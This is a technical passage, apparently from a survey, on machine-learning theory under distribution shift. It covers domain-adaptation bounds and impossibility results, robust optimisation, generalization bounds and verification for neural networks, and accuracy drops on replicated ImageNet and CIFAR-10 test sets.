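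Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that aligning the two distributions can fail completely. In their example, training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and 0 below. Inputs in use are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is always right in both environments. A network can align the distributions perfectly by adding 1 to every negative input and subtracting 1 from every positive one, which makes both uniform between 0 and 1. But the label is then 1 above 0.5 in training and 1 below 0.5 in use. At each point, any classifier that uses this feature is wrong in exactly one of the two environments, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect in training is always wrong in use.

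Without alignment, a simple threshold at −0.5 would have been wrong only half the time. Alignment turned a covariate shift into a concept shift by giving the same feature value to inputs with opposite labels. The bound still holds, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, and detecting this increase requires labels from P.

Alignment also causes errors when the classes differ in frequency between environments. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in training and 50% in use. With aligned features, the classifier calls the same share of patients ill in both environments, so its error rates in the two must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum, but it is only 7% for these figures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an example where an aligned classifier does worse than random guessing in the new environment, while one trained only on Q would have worked there.

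In experiments with three sets of handwritten or photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues found that a domain-adversarial network's accuracy on digits from the new set rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while its training accuracy kept improving. Digit frequencies differed between the sets, which fits the theory, though ordinary overfitting to the training set could produce a similar curve.

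Alignment selects the right feature only in some cases. Suppose two features each predict the label perfectly in training, and each keeps the same distribution in use, but the two no longer agree. A network can then rely on either one and have perfect alignment and no training error. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example where two solutions that are equally good by these measures have very different errors in use. If the first feature is instead always zero in use, only the second can be aligned, and *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows that alignment then succeeds.

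### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that when either Δ or λ is large, no algorithm can succeed in general with only labelled data from Q and unlabelled inputs from P. This holds even if the shift is known to be a covariate shift.

The proof that a small λ is necessary uses a fine grid of points between 0 and 1. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the inputs in use are the even-numbered points. The family consists of single thresholds, so two classifiers disagree on an interval. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so Δ is close to zero. The even points may all have label 1 or all have label 0. Both cases are covariate shifts, because no point occurs in both environments. The learner receives the same data in either case. Any classifier's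 errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case the learner will have an error of 50% or more at least half the time.

The construction for a small Δ also shows how reweighting can fail. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 above 0.9. All inputs in use lie above 0.9. Each classifier outputs 1 below its threshold and 0 above. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, with a training error of 10%. If the inputs in use have label 1, this classifier is always wrong in use, while a learner that reweights the training data to resemble those inputs moves the threshold to 1 and is always right. If they have label 0 instead, the unweighted classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. Interleaving training points and points in use above 0.9 makes both cases covariate shifts. λ is at most 0.2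 in both, and the learner again cannot tell which case it is in.

In practice, labels rarely alternate between neighbouring points like this, and an algorithm might exploit that. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, therefore make the much stronger assumptions that the environments overlap, with K at most 2, and that the learner has a very small family of classifiers containing a perfect one for P.

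A simple case shows why this is still not enough. Half of a finite set of N possible inputs has label 0 and the other half has label 1. Training inputs (from Q) come from the whole set, but inputs in use (from P) come from only one half. The perfect classifier for P therefore always gives the same answer, and the learner only has to find out which. If it knows nothing about how the halves are arranged, it can find out only when an unlabelled input from P matches a labelled one from Q. As in the birthday problem, matches become likely only when the number of examples is around √N. Ben-David shows that getting an error of at most 10% with probability 90% takes at least √(0.6N) examples, labelled and unlabelled combined. That is 775 for a million possible inputs, but about 870 trillion for inputs made up of 100 yes-or-no answers.

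However, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from P, which are usually easy to collect. An assumption that nearby inputs rarely have different labels also helps. Ben-David gives a guarantee under this assumption for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. One term in the guarantee shrinks only as m^(−1/(d + 1)) for m examples with d input variables, so with ten variables, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) summarises the available guarantees as requiring either overlapping inputs or a known form for the labelling rule.

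### Replacing the distance

Some recent theory avoids distances between distributions. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) instead uses a "modulus of transfer", written δ(ε). A classifier's excess error in an environment is its error there minus the error of the best classifier in its family. The modulus is the largest excess error under P among all classifiers in the family whose excess error under Q is at most ε. It is therefore an upper bound on the part of the mismatch penalty that refitting the same family on data from P could remove.

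The earlier example, y = x², shows the difference. Inputs move from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2, so the total variation is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite whichever family the designer fits. For straight lines, δ(0) is the gap of 4/3 found earlier between the old line and a refitted one. For quadratics, δ(ε) is about 254ε, which goes to zero with ε. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* finds that the same quantity underlies many existing measures of relatedness. But calculating δ requires knowing how the outputs behave under P, and the figure for quadratics is correct only if y = x² still holds above 1.

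*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) replaces the worst case with an average over the labelling rules the learner considers possible. It starts from a probability distribution over these rules and updates it on the labelled data from Q and the unlabelled data from P. The entropy that remains in the label of an input from P gives a lower bound on the error of any learner. In the grid example, if labels 0 and 1 are equally likely for the even points, the remaining entropy is 1 bit and no learner can have an expected error below 50%. If the designer is 99% sure that the even points have the same label as the odd ones, the entropy is 0.08 bits and the expected error can be as low as 1%. The 1% figure depends on the designer's 99% prior, which may itself be wrong.

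Other new results still use the older terms. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) studies learners that have some positive examples and an unlabelled mixture, as when a hospital has records of confirmed cases but not of confirmed healthy people. If the positive examples are not representative of the positives in the mixture, the bound includes a divergence measured using the family of classifiers and a joint error, much like Δ and λ.

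### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same bounds to choose a component. The designer sets a radius r and considers every distribution P within that distance of the training distribution Q. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the highest average loss over this set:

min over θ of max over P with D(P, Q) ≤ r of the average of ℓ_θ under P.

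D can be any of the distances. The robust planner described earlier applies the same principle to the transitions at each step. If D is the chi-squared divergence and r is not too large, the inner maximum is exactly the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss, so robust training favours components whose losses vary little between examples. With Wasserstein distance, the maximum is at most the average loss plus rL, so training favours components with a smooth loss.

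Suppose component A has a loss of 0.10 on every example, while component B has a loss of 0 on 90% of examples and 0.8 on the rest. Ordinary training selects B because its average loss is lower, at 0.08. B's loss has a standard deviation of 0.24, so robust training selects A once the radius exceeds 0.007. At a radius of 1, the worst-case loss is 0.10 for A and 0.32 for B. If no shift occurs, A's average loss is 0.02 higher than B's.

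If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the radius r does not affect which classifier robust training chooses. A classifier with ordinary error rate e has a worst-case error rate of e + √(r × e(1 − e)), which rises with e until it reaches 1, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Robust training can change the choice only when the sizes of the losses differ, as they do with log loss.

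The worst-case value is a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the average loss in any environment within the set. It does not bound the mismatch penalty, since some other component might do much better in the same environment.

The certificate also doesn't automatically extend to new data, because training uses only a finite sample from Q. A chi-squared ball around this sample contains only reweighted versions of the training examples. If the inputs are continuous, the ball does not contain Q itself, so a separate statistical argument has to cover new inputs. A Wasserstein ball does include new inputs, but with d > 2 input variables, the distance between a sample of n examples and Q generally shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With ten variables, halving the radius needed to include Q takes 1,024 times as much data. A smaller radius can be enough if the certificate only has to hold for a simple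 family of models.

Held-out data from Q can't be used to set the radius. They contain no shift, so choosing the radius that performs best on them would give a value near zero, except where a larger one reduces overfitting. Unlabelled inputs from P can reveal a change in the inputs but not a change in their relation to the outputs. The radius needed also grows rapidly with the number of inputs that shift. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows for a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in at most 69 independent inputs. Allowing for the same rise in 1,000 inputs takes a radius of about 22,000, which makes the certificate for a classifier with 5% error vacuous.

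Designers can avoid some of this pessimism by giving the set a narrower shape than a ball. If the data come from several hospitals, for example, the set can contain every mixture of their patients. The worst mixture is then the hospital with the highest loss, however many inputs there are. Training one classifier per hospital and taking a fixed average of their outputs is less safe. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Mansour and colleagues showed that such an average can have an error of 50% on a mixture even if each classifier is perfect on its own hospital. Weighting each classifier by how common the input is at its hospital instead keeps the error on the mixture no higher than the worst individual error. Both this guarantee and the robust certificate cover a new mixture of the same hospitals, but not a new hospital or a change in the relation between symptoms and disease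 at an existing one.

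## Why these bounds say little about large neural networks

The bounds based on distances between distributions apply to neural networks as they do to simpler classifiers, but they are usually vacuous for large networks. This is partly because the mathematics is loose, which researchers may improve, and partly because the bounds must cover inputs or labels for which there are no data.

### Networks that can fit anything

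Bounds on a classifier's true error usually add an allowance to its training error, because training chose the classifier from a large family. The simplest version counts the family's members. For one classifier fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With N classifiers, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. With probability 95%, every member of the family therefore satisfies

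true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln 20)/(2n)].

A uniform-convergence bound is a guarantee that covers the whole family at once. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each comes from a family of N = 2^32,000,000 members, so ln N is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the allowance is 13.6, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Finer measures of capacity depend on how freely the family can label a given set of inputs, rather than on how many members it has. They don't help much here, because networks can label inputs almost any way. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes experiments from 2017 in which Zhang and colleagues showed that networks used in practice easily fit random data. With random labels and ten classes, such a network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.9. An allowance that depends on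 the family and the inputs, but not on the labels, must therefore be at least 0.9, even when the labels are real and the network works well.

Held-out testing avoids this problem for the error under the training distribution Q. If the finished network is tested on 10,000 held-out examples, its true error is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points above the test result, whatever the family. But the family's capacity still affects Δ, the distance in the Ben-David bound, which depends on where two members of the family can disagree. To estimate Δ from samples, one looks for two networks that disagree on every sampled input from P and on none from Q. A family that can fit random labels contains such a pair even if both samples come from the same distribution. The estimate is then 1, so the bound is vacuous even when nothing has shifted. Testing the pair on fresh inputs gives an unbiased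 estimate for that pair, but only a lower limit on Δ.

### Why a smaller family may not help

Training never produces most of the networks in the family, so after 2017 many researchers derived bounds for smaller families, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained each network until it classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell with the number of examples m roughly as m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, using 16 times as much data cuts the error by about 70% but raises the bounds more than sixfold. The mismatch was smaller when training used larger batches.

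Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which no uniform-convergence bound can work, however small the family. The simplest is a linear classifier with two groups of inputs. A few inputs carry the signal and equal 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D inputs are Gaussian noise with a total variance of 32. One pass of training from zero weights sets the weights on the signal inputs to 2mu and the weights on the noise inputs to the sum of the noise in all training examples, each multiplied by its label.

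1. On every example, the signal adds 2mu · 2u = 4 to the score of the correct label.
2. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and variance 1,024m/D. If D is 1,000 times m, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier gets only about one new example in 26,000 wrong.
3. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 to the correct score, because the weights contain that example's own noise. The training error is zero.
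4. If one reverses the sign of the noise in every training example and keeps the signal and the label, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was as likely to be the training set as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of possible training sets, but these must be the same training sets for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound cannot exclude one dataset from every pair of original and reversed datasets. It must therefore hold for some classifier whose true error is close to 0 but whose error on one of the remaining datasets is 100%, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the family contains only classifiers that training produces and that have almost no true error.

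Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, although its error on new random points was low. Its boundary between the spheres was simple in most places but bent around each training point.

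The proof relies on datasets where the measured error is far above the true error, which is harmless. It might not apply to a bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to get one from existing techniques. They also leave open methods such as algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained classifier changes when one example changes, and training with explicit penalties on the weights. The proof is consistent with the theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that this theorem does not determine what happens with one particular algorithm on one particular distribution.

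### Multiplying the sensitivity of the layers

The Wasserstein bound depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the loss rather than on a family. For a network, the usual upper limit on L is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers of norm 3 give a limit of 3^10, or 59,049. For a shift of Wasserstein distance 0.01, the bound on the increase in loss is then about 590, even though the loss itself cannot exceed 1.

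The product of the layers' norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose every layer has two units. Odd layers multiply the first by 3 and the second by 1/3, and even layers do the reverse. Each layer has norm 3, but each consecutive pair returns a positive input unchanged, so the ten layers together have a constant of 1 and the same shift now adds 0.01.

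Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The product of the layers' constants can grow even as the network improves. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on handwritten digits, it grew in proportion to the number of training examples.

Even the exact value of L can give a vacuous bound. Suppose a network classifies colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and changing every value in one picture by 2/255 in the worst direction raises the loss from 0 to 1. That change has length 0.43, so L is at least 2.3. Brightening every picture by 0.1 moves each one a distance of 5.5, so the bound allows the loss to rise by almost 13, although the network may classify the brighter pictures just as well. L measures how fast the loss rises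 in the steepest direction at the most sensitive input, and a natural shift need not follow that direction.

### What verifiers can check

A verifier analyzes the network directly, without using Lipschitz constants. Given a set of inputs, it either proves that the network gives an acceptable output for all of them or finds a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units. Each unit can be on or off, so even a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns to consider.

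One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrates the difficulty by turning logical formulas into networks. Each input stands for a variable. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c), for example, outputs 0 exactly when at least one of three true-or-false variables is true. Adding the outputs of such units tests a whole formula, and further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether a formula can be true, a problem for which nobody has found a fast general method.

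Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. The best tools calculate limits on each unit's input. These limits often settle whether the unit is on or off, and when they don't, the tools try both possibilities. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. A case counts as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample.

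| Networks | Changes allowed | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier with 138 million weights | Between one pixel and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to certify | 1/255 to 8/255 in every pixel value | 38 of 60 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
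| Digit classifier | Slanted digits made by a generative network | 72 of 72 |

The organisers chose the 60 cases in the third row to include many hard ones. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases. These proofs may not be reliable, because the benchmark leaves out most cases with known counterexamples and so can't expose false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition.

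A verified network does come with a guarantee about shifted data. One classifier in the third row is right on 83.5% of ordinary test pictures and provably right on 66.0% under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. Apart from sampling error, its error rate is therefore at most 34% under any shift that stays within that limit and doesn't change the labels. Another network, trained for changes of 8/255, is right on 57.2% of ordinary test pictures and provably right on 35.5% under such changes.

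Natural shifts rarely stay within such limits. If a camera moves by one pixel, the values along a sharp black-and-white edge change by the full range, about 127 times the limit of 2/255. Raising the limit does not solve this, because once every value may change by half the range, the permitted set around every picture includes the same uniform grey picture, and no classifier can give that picture the right label for every original.

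The benchmark of slanted digits describes a natural change more directly. A generative network produces the slanted images, and the verifier checks the classifier for a range of the generator's settings. The proof covers only images the generator can make, so the generator is another assumed model that may be wrong.

### Outside the training data

Training data do not determine a network's output far from the inputs they cover, as with Hu and colleagues' channel estimator. But along any straight path away from the data, the output of a network of rectified linear units eventually becomes linear, because the network has finitely many linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved a stronger result in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021) for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, in the limit of very large width. Along every direction from the origin, the network's output approaches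 a linear function, and the difference in slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. They also gave conditions under which such a network extrapolates a linear relation correctly, chiefly that the training inputs cover every direction.

If the true relation is curved, the straight continuation is wrong. Suppose a network fits the earlier example, y = x², perfectly between 0 and 1 and then continues with its slope at 1. It outputs 2x − 1, so its mean squared error between 1 and 2 is 0.2, and at x = 10 it outputs 19 instead of 100. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help, because the error comes from the network's way of extrapolating, which is in effect part of its assumed model.

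Classifiers have a related fault because the score of each class also follows a straight line far from the data. The gap between the two highest scores therefore grows without limit, unless they rise at the same rate. As the gap grows, the probability the network assigns to the highest-scoring class approaches 100%.

### Bounds that favour simple networks

Weighting the networks partly solves the capacity problem. The counting bound treats all N networks alike, but the designer can instead give each network h a weight w(h) before seeing the data, as long as the weights add up to at most 1. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of failure according to these weights replaces ln N in the bound with ln(1/w(h)), which is small for networks given large weights. If a file of b bits can describe the network, w(h) can be 2^(−b). With 60,000 examples, an allowance of 0.1 then requires a file of at most about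 1,700 bits, and any allowance below 1 requires a file smaller than 22 kilobytes.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks with random weights. They replace ln(1/w(h)) with the relative entropy of the weight distribution after training with respect to a prior distribution chosen beforehand. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy applied such a bound to networks that separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They adjusted the weight distribution to minimize the bound and obtained upper bounds on the error of between 16% and 22%, for networks with a test error of about 3%.

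Later work extended such bounds to language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's architecture so that it could be compressed into a small file. They proved that its loss on new documents is at most 12.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 15.6 bits for guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens. Their bound on the share of tokens that the model predicts wrongly was 96.4%, so the guarantee was real but weak. In 2024 the group extended the method to a compressed model with 70 billion weights by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point. That bound applies to new tokens drawn after contexts from the training text, not to new documents.

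Nagarajan and Kolter point out that bounds of this kind apply to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are nearly vacuous in their own examples. This limitation matters for explaining why ordinary networks work, but it matters less to an engineer willing to use the compressed network.

More seriously for mismatch, all these bounds assume that the training examples come from the distribution in which the component will work. They bound the error under the training distribution Q, which a held-out test measures more accurately. If the component will work in a different environment P, the designer must still add a term for the shift from Q to P.

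### A bound for networks split by a radio link

He, Yu and Zhu (2026), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Channel-Induced Degradation in Edge Inference*, add such a term. They study a network whose first layers run on a phone and whose last layers run on a server, with a radio channel in between. They treat the channel as an extra layer with random weights, drawn from a distribution Q in training and P in use. With high probability, the expected loss in use exceeds the training loss by at most

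√{2a²[I + D(Q||P)]} + √{2b²[R + ln(√n/ε)]/(n − 1)}.

Here I measures how much the trained weights depend on the particular channels drawn in training, R is the relative entropy between the trained weights and the prior, ε is the probability that the bound fails, and a and b describe how widely the loss varies. The relative entropy D(Q||P) is the part of the bound that comes from assuming the wrong channel. It is infinite if the designer trains with a perfect channel and the real one fades continuously, because P then gives the perfect channel zero probability. He and colleagues derive another bound for this case, which uses a Lipschitz constant.

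The experiment is small, with 1,000 points in two dimensions, two classes and 64 hidden units. The table gives the results for the worst of the four channels, which has severe fading and strong noise. The last column is the training loss plus the bound on the gap.

| Channel in training | Training objective | Accuracy | Loss in use | Bound on loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Ordinary | 58% | 3.25 | 7.4 |
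| Same as in use | Ordinary | 84% | 0.36 | 4.3 |
| Perfect | Derived from the bound | 86% | 0.42 | 39.8 |
| Same as in use | Derived from the bound | 89% | 0.29 | 4.0 |

Every bound in the table is far above 0.69, the loss guaranteed by giving each class a probability of one half. The bounds also rank the networks incorrectly, since the highest is for a network with 86% accuracy and a much lower one is for a network with 58%. When training used the correct channel, the bound on the gap was between 3.3 and 3.9 on all four channels, although the loss in use was always lower than the training loss. He et al. call the bounds relatively loose.

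The bounds reported for training with a perfect channel may not be guarantees. A guarantee requires the network's largest possible sensitivity, which nobody can compute. In the training objective, He and colleagues replace it with the gradient at the current weights, which can be much smaller. If the reported bounds use the same substitute, they could be too low.

The objective derived from the bound is more useful than the bound itself. It multiplies the terms of the bound by 0.06, so its value no longer guarantees anything, but it discourages the network from overfitting to the channels drawn in training. With the correct channel in training, the objective raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points. On the worst channel, most of the improvement came from training with the correct channel, which raised accuracy from 58% to 84%.

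### A critic that looks for disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get much lower bounds by making an assumption about the true labels. Given the trained classifier h, labelled data from Q and unlabelled inputs from P, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on inputs from Q and disagree with it on inputs from P. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two disagree under P minus the rate under Q.

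If the critic happened to give the true labels, the discrepancy would be exactly the amount by which h's error rises. The assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. It follows that

error under P ≤ error under Q + discrepancy of the critic,

plus an allowance for sampling error. Suppose h has an error of 5% under Q, and the critic disagrees with it on 6% of inputs from Q and 30% from P. The bound is then 29%, and with 10,000 examples from each environment the allowance is 2.7 points.

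How useful the bound is depends on which critics are allowed. If the critic could be any network, and inputs from P looked different from inputs from Q, it could always agree with h on Q and disagree on P, making the bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear classifiers on the features or class scores computed by the original network. The bound is then vacuous only if some simple labelling rule is consistent with the training data but would make h wrong on every input in use. But if the true relation in P is more complicated than any such critic, the assumption can fail.

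The assumption has some intuitive support, because the critic's labels are chosen to make h wrong and the true labels are not. But Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the theorem gives no independent reason to trust the bound. The evidence has to come from experiments. They tested the bound on many image datasets, including satellite photographs, drawings and household objects, with networks trained in several ways. They report that it held "effectively 100% of the time" and stayed informative even when accuracy fell by 70 percentage points. The few failures all involved one type of learned features. Features trained to look the same in both environments are an obvious danger, because a critic that uses them cannot behave differently on P and Q.

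Methods that only estimate accuracy without labels offer no comparable guarantee. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ODP-Bench* that most of these methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

Training cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements, so the critic is trained to minimise a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that minimising the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use need not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The critic's discrepancy can then be too small, which makes the bound too low.

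The critic should disagree with h wherever an input is more common in use than in training. With ten classes, the smooth loss as Marchant and colleagues write it makes the critic disagree only where the input is more than 1.8 times as common. Suppose half of the training inputs become 1.5 times as common in use and the other half become half as common. The best critic has a discrepancy of 25 percentage points, but the critic that minimises the smooth loss agrees with h everywhere, so its discrepancy is zero. If h has an error of 5% in training, all of it in the half that became more common, its error in use is 7.5%, while the bound stays at 5%.

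With two classes the threshold is 1 and the fault disappears. The fault also has no effect if every input clearly belongs to one environment or the other, which may be why the bound held so often in the original experiments. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this fault. Training critics with it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so the original critics had usually missed the maximum. The corrected bound is therefore higher, but more likely to hold.

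### What better mathematics could change

No proof can remove the need for assumptions. Suppose a share s of the inputs in use comes from a region with no training data, and nothing is known about the labels there. The network could be wrong on all of those inputs, so no valid bound on its error can be below s. More data from Q, a larger network or a faster verifier would not change this. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation show that unlabelled inputs from P would not change it either.

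Researchers can make more progress on other obstacles. The figure of 59,049 for ten layers comes from a crude way of combining norms, and a better calculation can reduce it. Verification is NP-complete, so probably no verifier can be fast on every network, but designers can train networks that are easier to verify if they accept some loss of accuracy. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, a method of proof fails even though the network's error on new data from Q is small, as an ordinary held-out test would show.

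## How far accuracy falls on new data, and why

Bounds on the loss are rarely useful for large networks, so researchers measure the loss instead. Most of the figures they report are shortfalls, because few studies also train a network in the new environment.

### Two test sets, built twice

The mildest shift comes from repeating the original data collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two datasets that had dominated image-classification research for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The team drew new images from the original sources, the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and matched the search terms behind each class. Two graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 candidates by the original instructions,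 and paid online workers checked the ImageNet candidates. The new test sets have 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every network was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain these drops, because the sampling error is only about one point.

Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is evidence against one explanation for the drop in accuracy, that researchers had overused the old test sets. They had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same images. If some of the resulting progress had been specific to those images, later networks would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The comparison would not detect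 overuse that lowered every network's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

### The dispute over selection

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. ImageNet's makers had kept an image only if most workers agreed that it showed the named object. The share who agree is called the selection frequency, and it averaged 0.71 for the original images in the team's own survey. The team built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of candidates, using a different selection frequency rule for each.

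| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. The matched version became the standard because it seemed the fairest copy.

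Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that ImageNet-v2 was not a faithful copy of ImageNet. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured share who selected it as matching its label was noisy. Unfiltered Flickr images are mostly less clear than ImageNet images, so a Flickr candidate that eight out of ten workers select is more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be an unclear image that scored well by chance. In the paper's simple model of this process, with ten workers per image, only 71% of the matched set resembles ImageNet and 29% resembles unfiltered Flickr.

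When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Reweighting the new images to correct for this difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements per image still leave some noise. The drop was 4.6 points with one method of correcting for that noise and 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5, with another.

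By this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from images that people also find less clear, so much of the shortfall probably reflects a harder test rather than a mismatch penalty. The correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the networks.

### Accuracy on the line

Whether better networks lose less accuracy depends on how you measure the loss. The table uses the published accuracies of five systems. Its last column uses the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a Gaussian's cumulative probability equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

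| System | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Errors multiplied by | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

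The best CIFAR-10 network lost the fewest points, but its errors nearly tripled. On the probit scale, all three CIFAR-10 systems lost the same amount. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern. Each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − t), with Φ the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, as before. If difficulties are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the probit scale is

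(s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

Accuracies on two test sets then lie on a straight line, however skilled the networks are. If the test sets differ only in mean difficulty, every network loses the same amount.

Later networks have surpassed the 2019 scores, but the pattern has lasted. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) reported accuracy of about 91% on the original ImageNet images and about 84% on the new ones, for a network pretrained on a far larger collection. A loss of 0.35 on the probit scale predicts 84%. The drop was 7 points instead of 11 because accuracy was higher, and the network was no more robust than the old trend implied.

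Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines on other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation between models on several alternatives to the CIFAR-10 test set. It also held for two collections from *WILDS*. The line explained 98% of the variation for satellite images, where models were tested on images taken years after the training images and scored by their accuracy in the worst region. For animal photographs from cameras in new places, it explained 88% among pretrained networks but only 54% among networks trained from scratch. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classification followed the same line as deep networks.

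The distance bounds allow accuracy after a shift to lie anywhere within a wide band, so they don't predict that the measured accuracies fall well below the originals or that they can be closely predicted from them. Miller and colleagues derive a linear relation between original and shifted accuracy in a simple case.

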